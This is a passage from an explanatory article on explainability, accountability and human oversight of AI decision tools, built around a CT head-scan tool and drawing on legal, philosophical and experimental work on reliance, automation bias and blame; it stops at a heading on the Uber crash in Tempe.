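# Explanation, training and accountability in AI products

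## What do explainability, accountability and oversight mean for an AI product?

An AI product is software that an organisation sells or uses to turn data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as whether a scan shows a bleed or whether an applicant suits a job. Laws, technical standards and professional guidelines commonly call for such a product to be explainable, for someone to be accountable for it and for people to oversee it. Explaining an output means giving reasons for it that a particular audience can understand and use. Being accountable means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can judge it. Overseeing a system means watching it in use and stepping in to reduce harm.

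Many lawmakers and experts believe that nobody can answer for an AI product unless someone can explain its decisions and the people who run and supervise it have had training (the term in EU law is "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks). Disagreement over this view is partly about evidence and partly due to writers using the same words in different senses.

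### One tool and the people around it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, uses the example of a tool that reads CT scans of the head for signs of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). The tool highlights suspect regions, attaches a probability score and moves worrying scans up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist can accept, ignore or override its suggestions, and signs the final report. The tool performs worse when the patient moved during the scan, when earlier surgery has changed the anatomy, or when the scanner differs from those that produced its training data. A missed bleed can delay an operation, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment for a healthy patient.

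The company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the hospital that uses it in its own work is the deployer. The radiologist, who works with the tool scan by scan, is the operator. (EU law defines "operator" differently, to include providers, deployers and other companies.) A supervisor watches the tool and its operators across many cases and can change or stop its use. In the example, a senior radiologist, who audits diagnoses, shares this role with a clinical safety officer, who watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time. The patient is the affected person, who never uses the tool and may not know it exists.

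These are roles, and one person can fill several. Gaube and colleagues point out that a radiologist who uses the tool to make a diagnosis also oversees it whenever they check its output, and may report a recurring fault to the people who monitor the whole system.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Writers on AI have largely borrowed their definition of accountability from the study of public administration. Writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior,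 a court, an audit office, a parliament or a professional tribunal.

Suppose the head-scan tool fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist agrees with it, and the patient is harmed. A disciplinary tribunal summons the radiologist, who first has to report which scan it was, what the tool showed and how long the reading took. The tribunal then questions that account, asking whether it was reasonable to rely on the tool for a patient who had recently had surgery. Finally, it passes judgment. According to Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because a penalty is possible, whether or not one follows. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because the effect can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish and rely on others to act on their findings.

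The definition excludes transparency and control, which are both sometimes taken for accountability. A hospital that publishes the tool's error rates on its website is being transparent, but no particular forum has to question it about them. A rule that every flagged scan needs a second reader is a form of control, because it directs people's conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify anything. An override button is also a means of control, and accountability begins when somebody has to explain why they did or did not press it. They must explain their own conduct, but whether they can do so without also explaining the machine is contested.

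Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, which arises with any AI product because many people contribute to the outcome. The provider's engineers chose the training data, a hospital committee bought the tool, a clinical lead wrote the protocol and a radiologist signed the report. A forum can hold the organisation responsible as a single actor, or start with the person at the top and work down the chain of command. It can also hold any member responsible for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do, which he considers the most morally adequate approach. With a head-scan tool, however, the radiologist could be blamed for the engineers' mistakes because the report carries the radiologist's name and not theirs.

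Later work on AI keeps most of this definition but changes some details. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) counts developers, deployers, manufacturers and users among the possible actors, and courts and auditors among the forums. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) separates the forum from the principal, the party that delegated the task, because in health care these are often different organisations. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds an explicit element for the standards the forum uses to judge. This is useful because a tribunal with no agreed standard for when a radiologist may rely on a tool has no basis for a verdict.

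Responsibility and liability are closely related to accountability, and usage varies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes the three in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of its AI principles. There, liability generally means adverse legal consequences of what someone did or failed to do. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, whether or not it has moral or legal implications. Accountability is the expectation that organisations will make their systems work properly and be able to demonstrate it. This definition does not require a forum, so it is closer to the broad sense that Bovens set aside. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* instead treats liability and responsibility, meaning obligations fixed in advance, as parts of accountability.

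Responsibility, liability and accountability can exist separately. The radiologist is responsible for reading the scan properly even if nobody ever asks about it. The provider may be liable for a defective product and pay damages in a settlement without anyone having to explain anything. A manager who has to justify a run of missed bleeds to the hospital's board is accountable to that board, even if nobody broke the law.

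### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. For the head-scan tool, that would include what data it was trained on, which patients it suits, which version was running on a given night and who signed off the result. A hospital could have all of this on file and still not know why the tool missed a particular bleed.

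Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and means that a person can understand its inner workings from input to output. A short decision tree is interpretable because it reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, while a large neural network trained on images generally is not.

Explainability is the capacity of a system, or of the people using it, to give reasons for an output in a form that a particular audience can understand and use. A tool whose model nobody can follow may still provide a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of a medical scan that supposedly weighed most in the result. The heatmap may help a radiologist decide whether to look again at one corner of the image, but it will be of little use to a patient who wants to know why treatment came late.

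An explanation can also satisfy its audience and be false. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. If a heatmap highlights the relevant part of the brain but the network was responding to a quirk of the scanner, the radiologist has a plausible but false explanation. Gaube and colleagues list misleading heatmaps among the ways in which technology meant to support oversight can fail.

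Official documents sometimes use these words in other senses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST uses transparency to cover what happened in a system, explainability to cover how the system reached a decision, and interpretability to cover why it did so and what the result means to the user. Interpretability in this sense concerns the meaning of an output in context, which is close to what many others would call an explanation. NIST also holds that "accountability presupposes transparency". Bovens would agree that a forum needs information, but he argues that providing information does not amount to accountability unless there is a forum.

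### Human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when their professional judgement, set criteria or the law indicate that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it leads to a "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

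Oversight is deliberate, so a hospital has to assign people to the job and prepare them for it. A radiologist who happens to notice a string of false alarms is not enough. Oversight also includes intervention, so the overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. Oversight is judged by harm, so an arrangement with staff, a dashboard and a written procedure can still fail.

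An organisation may also expect more or less from oversight. The least demanding form is handover, in which a person takes over when the system breaks down or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, because the person has to spot a wrong output that looks like any other. The most ambitious aim is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. Operators and supervisors also intervene on different scales (Gaube and colleagues sort oversight into several layers). A radiologist who finds a false alarm corrects one report, while a clinical lead who sees a pattern of false alarms can suspend the tool for a whole group of patients and notify the provider.

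The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar definition with more requirements. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. This is a sensible description of what a good operator needs, but an awkward definition, because it assumes that training is necessary when whether training makes people better at the job should be tested.

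### Accepting and overriding

Each time an operator reviews an output, there are two facts to record, whether the system was right and whether the operator accepted or overrode it. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject and adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. It separates appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a radiologist may distrust the tool but follow it anyway because the queue is long.

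Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, is one cause of over-reliance. It is harder to demonstrate than to allege. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have frequently agreed with the tool if it were usually right. The EDPS also describes an experiment on mammograms, which is better evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was incorrect, among experienced readers as well as beginners.

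Overriding a tool's correct answers affects the final count as much as accepting its wrong ones. In a made-up case, the head-scan tool answers "bleed" or "no bleed" on 1,000 scans and is right on 900. The radiologist catches 40 of the tool's 100 errors but also overrides 45 correct answers, which leaves 895 scans read correctly, five fewer than the tool got right alone.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
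|---|---|---|
| System right (900) | 855 correct results | 45 new errors (under-reliance) |
| System wrong (100) | 60 errors remain (over-reliance) | 40 errors caught |

The number of errors after review is the system's own errors, minus those the operator catches, plus the correct answers the operator overturns. Here that is 100 − 40 + 45 = 105, five more than without review.

The radiologist in this example accepted 95% of the tool's correct answers, so they were not especially careless. But correct answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a small rate of mistaken overrides adds more errors than a much higher rate of catches removes. If the same radiologist, with the same two rates, used a poorer tool that is right on only 800 scans, they would catch 80 errors and add 40, and total errors would fall from 200 to 160. With a better tool, right on 980 scans, they would catch 8 and add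 49, and total errors would rise from 20 to 61. A reviewer can therefore reduce errors with a mediocre system and increase them with a good one, although real people would probably adjust their rates as they learned how good the tool was.

The hospital may still have good reason to keep the radiologist, because some errors do more harm than others. If the 40 errors the radiologist caught were missed bleeds, and the 45 new ones were false alarms that a second scan would clear up, the trade may be well worth making. The calculation also works only when there are two possible answers. When there are more, an operator can rightly reject the system's answer and then choose another wrong one, so catching an error no longer guarantees fixing it.

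The example does show that the presence of a reviewer doesn't prove a system is safe. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can worsen a system's results, whether people accept its suggestions blindly or reject them on principle. Gaube and colleagues write of an "illusion of control" where overseers are present but the risk is no lower. The hospital's ordinary records would do little to dispel that illusion, because they would show 85 overrides in 1,000 scans, which looks like the work of an alert and independent radiologist. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organisations track the rate at which overseers detect errors as well as how often they override the system. Unlike the override rate, the error detection rate can be calculated only if someone knows which scans really showed a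 bleed.

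## Does accountability require that an AI system can be explained?

A radiologist who accepts the head-scan tool's answer of "no bleed" may later have to justify doing so to a tribunal. Many people think the radiologist cannot do this unless somebody can also say why the tool gave that answer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To answer for a decision is to give the reasons for it to someone who can question them.
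2. When an operator relies on an AI system, some of the reasons for the decision lie inside the system.
3. If the system is opaque, meaning that nobody can say why it produced one output and not another, those reasons are missing from the account.
4. Without them, a tribunal cannot tell who was at fault, the provider cannot correct the fault, and the affected person has nothing specific to appeal against.

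Mitja Kara gives a typical version of this argument in a short essay on explainable AI. Kara adds that regulators struggle to enforce laws on discrimination and malpractice when they cannot trace how a decision came about.

The middle steps of the argument are the most open to question. The radiologist might tell the tribunal that the tool had found 97 of the last 100 bleeds at the hospital, that the patient had lain still and had never had surgery, and that the radiologist had also checked the scan and seen nothing suspicious. These are all reasons the tribunal can question, but none of them concerns the inside of the network. Much of the dispute is about whether a good reason for relying on a system is also a good enough reason for the decision that followed.

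### When the law asks people for reasons

The law requires people to explain only some of their decisions, which gives a benchmark for machines. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, identifies three conditions under which US law and social custom oblige a human decision-maker to explain a decision. The decision must have affected someone other than the decision-maker. Knowing whether it was wrong must be of some use, for instance because a court could award compensation. There must also be some reason to suspect an error, such as a forbidden input, a bizarre result or a decision-maker with something to gain.

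These conditions are matters of degree, and a severe injury can make up for weak grounds for suspicion. A missed bleed that left a patient disabled would meet all of them, but a routine all-clear that nobody has reason to doubt would not, so the benchmark does not support requiring an explanation for every output. Explanations also take time. Hospitals require newly qualified doctors to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but mostly don't require this of experienced doctors, who would see fewer patients if they had to do it.

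In some areas, US law does not require reasons. Under strict product liability, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without any inquiry into how the manufacturer chose the design, though this does not by itself hold anybody to account in Bovens's sense. Judges must explain criminal sentences, but nobody can compel a jury to explain its verdict. In cases about jury selection, employment or housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to shift the burden of explanation onto the decision-maker.

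Where the law does require an explanation, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the requirement is narrower than people fear. The explanation generally has to show which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or why two similar cases came out differently. An outsider can often establish these things by experiment. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can resubmit the same application with only the race changed. The investigator does not need to see inside the model, so the company can keep its trade secrets.

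The paper makes this measurable by treating the explanation as a separate, simpler rule that takes the same input as the AI system and makes its own prediction. The explanation is faithful for a given case if the rule and the system give the same answer for that case and for slightly altered versions of it. A regulator could then check how often an explanation is faithful and could, for example, require it to be faithful in certain kinds of case.

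Changing an input and rerunning the system works best when everybody knows in advance which factors will matter and the system records them. An investigator can edit the income on a loan form but cannot easily edit "earlier surgery" out of a CT scan, or change a face's gender and nothing else. If a system discards its inputs, the investigator cannot rerun the decision, whereas a doctor can usually reconstruct some reasons afterwards, however unreliably. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that AI systems should, for now, have to explain themselves wherever a human would, so that nobody can escape scrutiny by handing a decision to a machine. They ask for explainability in those cases, but not interpretability.

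### What affected people need

Courts and regulators usually examine a decision after it has gone wrong, but people subject to a system also need to know beforehand what to expect from it. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to meet them, and challenging mistakes or unfair treatment. She thinks this interest is strong enough to justify a right in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and where others have power over them, such as the courts, the welfare system and much of the labour market.

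One of her examples is a model called IMPACT, which Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers and identify poor performers for dismissal. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. They could not have changed their teaching to meet the standard or shown that it had been misapplied.

A similar dispute in Houston reached a federal court. The school district rated teachers with a commercial model that estimated their effect on pupils' test scores, and it used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. The company that made the model treated its methods as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward because they had no meaningful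 way to check their scores. The judge rejected a separate claim that the model was too crude to use. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

The Houston case strongly supports the claim that secrecy defeats appeals. It gives weaker support for requiring explainability, because the teachers' problem was that they could not check the calculation. A teacher who could rerun it might find that somebody had entered the wrong class list, without learning why the model weighted results as it did. Even a clear explanation of the theory behind the model would not have revealed that error.

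Vredenburgh considers a related objection, that affected people need only evidence of unfairness, not an explanation. She describes Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had no explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. But she argues that most applicants would not know from a score alone that there was anything to object to. They would need to know what the employer thought the score measured and why it mattered for the job.

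The explanation she has in mind is fairly general. It gives the rule behind the decision and the reasons for having that rule, and for people who want to plan ahead, it adds what generally causes success or failure. In her Australian example, the government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year. If a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the algorithm would credit them with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had no work and rightly claimed benefits. Anyone who knows the rule can see this mistake without inspecting the code.

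Unlike that algorithm, a neural network generally does not follow a simple rule. Vredenburgh suggests that organisations could keep the complex model for making decisions and explain those decisions with a simpler model that approximates it. This keeps the cost down, but a rule that matches the complex model in 95% of cases may be false in the case being appealed, and people disproportionately appeal unusual decisions. She accepts that a false explanation is useless or harmful to the person who relies on it, so her proposal needs the kind of case-by-case check that Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe.

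Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right here at all. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), accept that explanations sometimes matter but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. (Whether any statute grants such a right is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Is tested reliability enough?

Some critics go further and hold that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation, even in high-risk work. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes three influential versions of this view and argues against them.

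Alex London (2019) draws on medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments long before anyone understood how they worked. He argues that if an opaque system diagnoses more accurately than an explainable one, insisting on the explainable one means that some patients' diseases go undetected and others have unnecessary tests. This argument applies only where explainability reduces accuracy, and Buijsman points to several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two.

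Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors are justified in trusting a system that comes from a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. The evidence for reliability includes how people designed, tested and maintained the system, as well as what experts know about the subject. For example, a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not count as reliable even if it did well in a test, because experts have good grounds to think that faces do not reveal criminality.

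Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that the problems people usually want explanations to solve can each be solved another way. Discrimination, for example, shows up in differences in outcomes across groups, so engineers can measure and reduce it without knowing how the model works. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly agree, noting that some kinds of discrimination are visible only in aggregate, but they add that overall statistics are not enough to assign blame for a particular decision. A hospital may know that its tool misses 3% of bleeds without knowing whether one patient's missed bleed was unavoidable or happened because somebody set up a scanner wrongly.

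Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing a system's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It is insufficient because people who read the code may be unable to predict what it will do, and cannot tell whether it is the code the organisation ran. It is unnecessary because an organisation can use cryptography to commit to a secret decision rule in advance, and later prove that a given decision followed from the rule without revealing it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider such guarantees the best form of accountability where they are possible, as with a lottery, but think that most real problems are too loosely defined for them.

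A proof of this kind could have shown a Houston teacher that the company had applied the same formula to everyone, but not whether the formula was a sensible measure of teaching or whether the class list was right. Verification and explanation therefore address different complaints, and an organisation that offers only one will leave some people without an answer.

### From an accurate system to an accurate decision

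Buijsman argues that if outcomes are what matter, as defenders of reliability hold, then we should look at the accuracy of the final decision. He adds that in high-risk settings, a person usually makes that decision after receiving the system's advice. People reject good advice and accept bad advice, so a more accurate system may not produce more accurate decisions. He relies on two experiments in particular, and one supports his argument much better than the other.

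*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. Buijsman reports that the AI was 86% accurate, but that people who saw its verdict without an explanation went from 55.5% correct to 53.9%, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. He concludes that the AI's much greater accuracy therefore made no difference.

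This misreads the design, because Schemmer and colleagues deliberately picked reviews so that the model was wrong about half of those each participant saw, although it was right 86% of the time in general. Following the AI every time would have given a score of 50%, lower than people managed alone, so participants' reluctance to follow it was quite reasonable overall. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when people ignore a system that is better than they are.

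Its findings on explanations support Buijsman's case more strongly. Half the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI's verdict. When they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for people who saw only the verdict. They were about as good at resisting wrong advice (69.5% against 71.9%, a difference that could easily be chance). With explanations, people's scores rose 2.5 points from their first answers, while the other group's fell 1.6 points, although the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. More recently, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no sign that they helped people tell correct from incorrect advice.

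The other experiment is a better test of the claim that accuracy fails to carry over. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick candidates solely for their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always, and he told them how good their AI was. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

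Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often. Advice of any quality improved on working alone, but the better of the two imperfect systems did not produce better decisions. Jason Collins, a critic of the study, worked out the percentages from its regression results in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024):

| Recruiter's support | AI's own accuracy | Accuracy of recruiters' decisions |
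|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point gap between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua found a significant difference only with a score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence. The study is therefore weak evidence for its popular summary, that better AI makes people perform worse. It matters more for Buijsman's argument that the decisions did not visibly improve when the AI was ten points more accurate.

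Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model of effort. A person receives the AI's signal and estimates the probability *P* that the candidate is good. Checking the application properly takes effort *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The person checks only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, meaning they are still unsure enough after seeing the signal. A more accurate AI makes people surer, so they check less often.

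Some numbers show how this can backfire. Suppose that half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1, so that people stop checking once they are more than 90% sure. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the model implies that they accept its verdict unchecked in 20% of cases and end up wrong in 1% of all cases. With one that is right 85% of the time, they accept it unchecked in 51% of cases and end up wrong in 1.6%. The better system leads to more errors because it switches off more of the checking. (With a perfect system the errors disappear again.)

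But Dell'Acqua's model assumes, for simplicity, that anyone who checks finds the right answer. Recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time. If recruiters had checked the 85% accurate AI more carefully, they might well have overruled it wrongly more often, so it is not obvious that they paid too little attention. Collins argues that they should have deferred to the AI more, since accepting every recommendation from the better AI would have made them right 85% of the time. He would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate, because the treatment was weak and the result only just reached statistical significance. Even if it did replicate, he thinks nobody could tell what caused it, because the instructions both gave a higher accuracy figure for the better AI and praised it more warmly.

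This reply is awkward for Buijsman, because someone who cares only about outcomes can accept that people waste a good system's accuracy and conclude that the people should be removed. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system gives better results after all the difficulties of oversight and correction are counted, outcomes provide no argument against it. He doubts that this will happen often where people have to follow or overrule the system's decision. His position is stronger for jobs where the overseer has information that the system lacks, as when a radiologist can see from the notes that the patient has had surgery. The recruiters had little such information to add, so his position is weaker for their task.

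The recruiters' experiment also doesn't show that explanations would have helped, since no recruiter received one. Buijsman admits that many experiments have found little or no benefit from the usual kinds of explanation. He argues that those explanations did not help participants understand the system, since participants who saw them were no better at predicting what it would do. He may be right, and he cites a few studies in which explanations made for the task reduced over-reliance. But much of the case for explanations then depends on kinds that nobody has yet produced for most systems.

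His other outcome-based argument concerns mistakes discovered later. People who appeal against a decision may accept all the facts but dispute the reasoning, which they cannot do unless they know what it was. Engineers can also repair a system more precisely if they know why it failed, although sometimes the pattern of errors is enough. For example, when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down, the moon's shape and colour made the likely cause clear.

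### Explaining the decision and not the model

Buijsman argues that organisations can use opaque AI in high-risk work if someone can still explain the final decision, which he thinks is possible when the system has a suitable role. He does not require that the system itself be explained, because he thinks nobody can yet do this properly and a strict requirement would amount to a ban.

His main example is a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It proposes possibilities to consider and suggests tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then diagnoses from the test results and can defend the diagnosis by citing them, without mentioning the AI. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and the patient had further tests if either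 flagged the mammogram. A health insurer used AI to approve straightforward claims automatically and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without seeing any AI advice and so could give reasons for every rejection.

He wants organisations to avoid the common arrangement in which the system proposes the decision and a person signs it off. That would include a score that amounts to "reject this applicant" or "this suspect will reoffend", even though an official may disagree with it. It would also include the part of the head-scan tool that gives the probability of a bleed, because that is very nearly the radiologist's own conclusion. Moving worrying scans up the worklist is easier to defend, provided the radiologist then reads each scan without seeing the score. The hospital could also let the radiologist reach a view first, then use the tool to pick out disagreements for a second reader.

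These designs still leave some decisions unexplained. In the Swedish study, women whom only the AI flagged went through the worry of further tests, and nobody could tell them exactly why. Buijsman accepts that a referral is itself a high-stakes decision, but relies on doctors making the diagnosis independently. A sepsis tool that never suggests the crucial test can also cause a doctor to miss the diagnosis, even though the doctor can fully explain their conclusion from the tests that were done. Somebody still has to monitor the tool for such omissions, which requires measuring its performance across many patients, as the defenders of reliability say.

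His proposal also requires more labour. The insurer saved work on the claims it paid automatically but had to assess all the others from scratch. An organisation that bought AI so that one person could sign off hundreds of recommendations a day would lose most of the saving, which is probably the main obstacle to adopting his proposal.

### What practitioners believe

Many people who work on AI governance would consider Buijsman's compromise too lenient. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of 30 experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. *AI Explainability*, their article on the results, republished by Data Privacy Brasil, reports that 77% disagreed or strongly disagreed. Several warned that overseers who do not understand how a system reaches its conclusions end up rubber-stamping them.

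The result reflects the opinions of a small, hand-picked panel, and the wording of the statement limits what we can conclude from it. Someone could reject the statement because they think oversight fails without explanations, or because they think explanations serve other purposes, such as appeals, even when oversight is good. The panel's answers include both views. Renato Leite Monteiro, of the technology group e&, stressed people's ability to challenge decisions about them, while Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank was concerned that oversight would become superficial.

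The article also quotes sceptics. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that the most advanced systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki thought modern systems had become so complex that their behaviour cannot always be described clearly. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank wanted people to specify what needs explaining, to whom and why. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute held that oversight does not remove the need for explainability, but that organisations must rely on strong oversight and subject expertise when explanation is impossible.

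## Can people be held responsible for a system they were not trained to oversee?

If an organisation relies on human oversight because it cannot explain its system, the overseer may be blamed when oversight fails. Many people think this is fair only if the organisation has trained the overseer. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment involving a drone crash, sets out the usual basis for this view, which is that people are typically morally responsible only if their actions led to the outcome and they understood the situation well enough. A radiologist who never learned that the head-scan tool performs worse after surgery had no particular reason to distrust its all-clear, so it seems unfair to blame them for accepting it.

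Strictly, this argument shows that the radiologist needs knowledge, and training is only one way to get it. Someone who has used the tool for years may know its weaknesses without having taken a course, while someone who has taken the course may remember none of it. Ignorance isn't always an excuse either. A radiologist who knew they did not understand the tool but relied on it anyway has something to answer for, as does the hospital that gave it to them. The argument is strongest against the organisation, which chose the overseer and could have prepared them. (EU law requires this in some cases, as the next section explains.)

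Control matters as well as knowledge. In the drone experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This shows how responsible people think they are, which may differ from how responsible they actually are.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, develop these ideas into four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective:

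- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do.
- **Self-control:** they can choose a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
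- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and that a person who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. If they are right, a radiologist whose hospital gives them no real power over the tool can't oversee it effectively or fairly be blamed for the outcome. The conditions can be met to different degrees and by several people at once, so blaming the radiologist does not absolve the hospital. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their account as a definition of legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.

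They think training could in principle help with all four conditions, but each also depends on other things. Applied to the head-scan tool, their analysis looks roughly like this:

| Condition | What training can add | What else the radiologist needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice in overriding the tool quickly | A working override, authority to use it and time to act |
| Epistemic access | Experience of the tool's typical errors | Medical expertise, clear displays and time to read the scan |
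| Self-control | Ability to notice when attention is slipping | Rest and a job that holds their attention |
| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the role requires | Motivation and no conflicting targets |

The links between training and the conditions are based mostly on reasoning rather than measurement, and Sterz and colleagues say that some need considerable empirical research. But it is fairly clear that training can improve knowledge the most and causal power the least. A course cannot give the radiologist more minutes per scan or permission to depart from the hospital's protocol. It also cannot guarantee good intentions, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make them more likely.

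Overseers may also have formal authority to override a system but find it hard to use. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers who have to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand because they fear they could not justify rejecting it. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that organisations are required to have someone who can override the system but then penalise that person for doing it. If operators have to justify only their rejections, even well-trained ones have a reason to accept the system's output.

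### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of the person.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators' actions made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had left them without the information they needed, and its managers had ignored recurring problems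 with clogged filters.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, is a harder case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The pilots should have known how to recover from a stall. But the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Elish argues that years of monitoring an autopilot had also left the junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand. More training might have helped them, but it would not have removed the misleading warning.

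Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. She studied a few well-known accidents and how Americans perceived them, so her work shows that moral crumple zones can occur but not how common they are.

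### The Uber crash in Tempe

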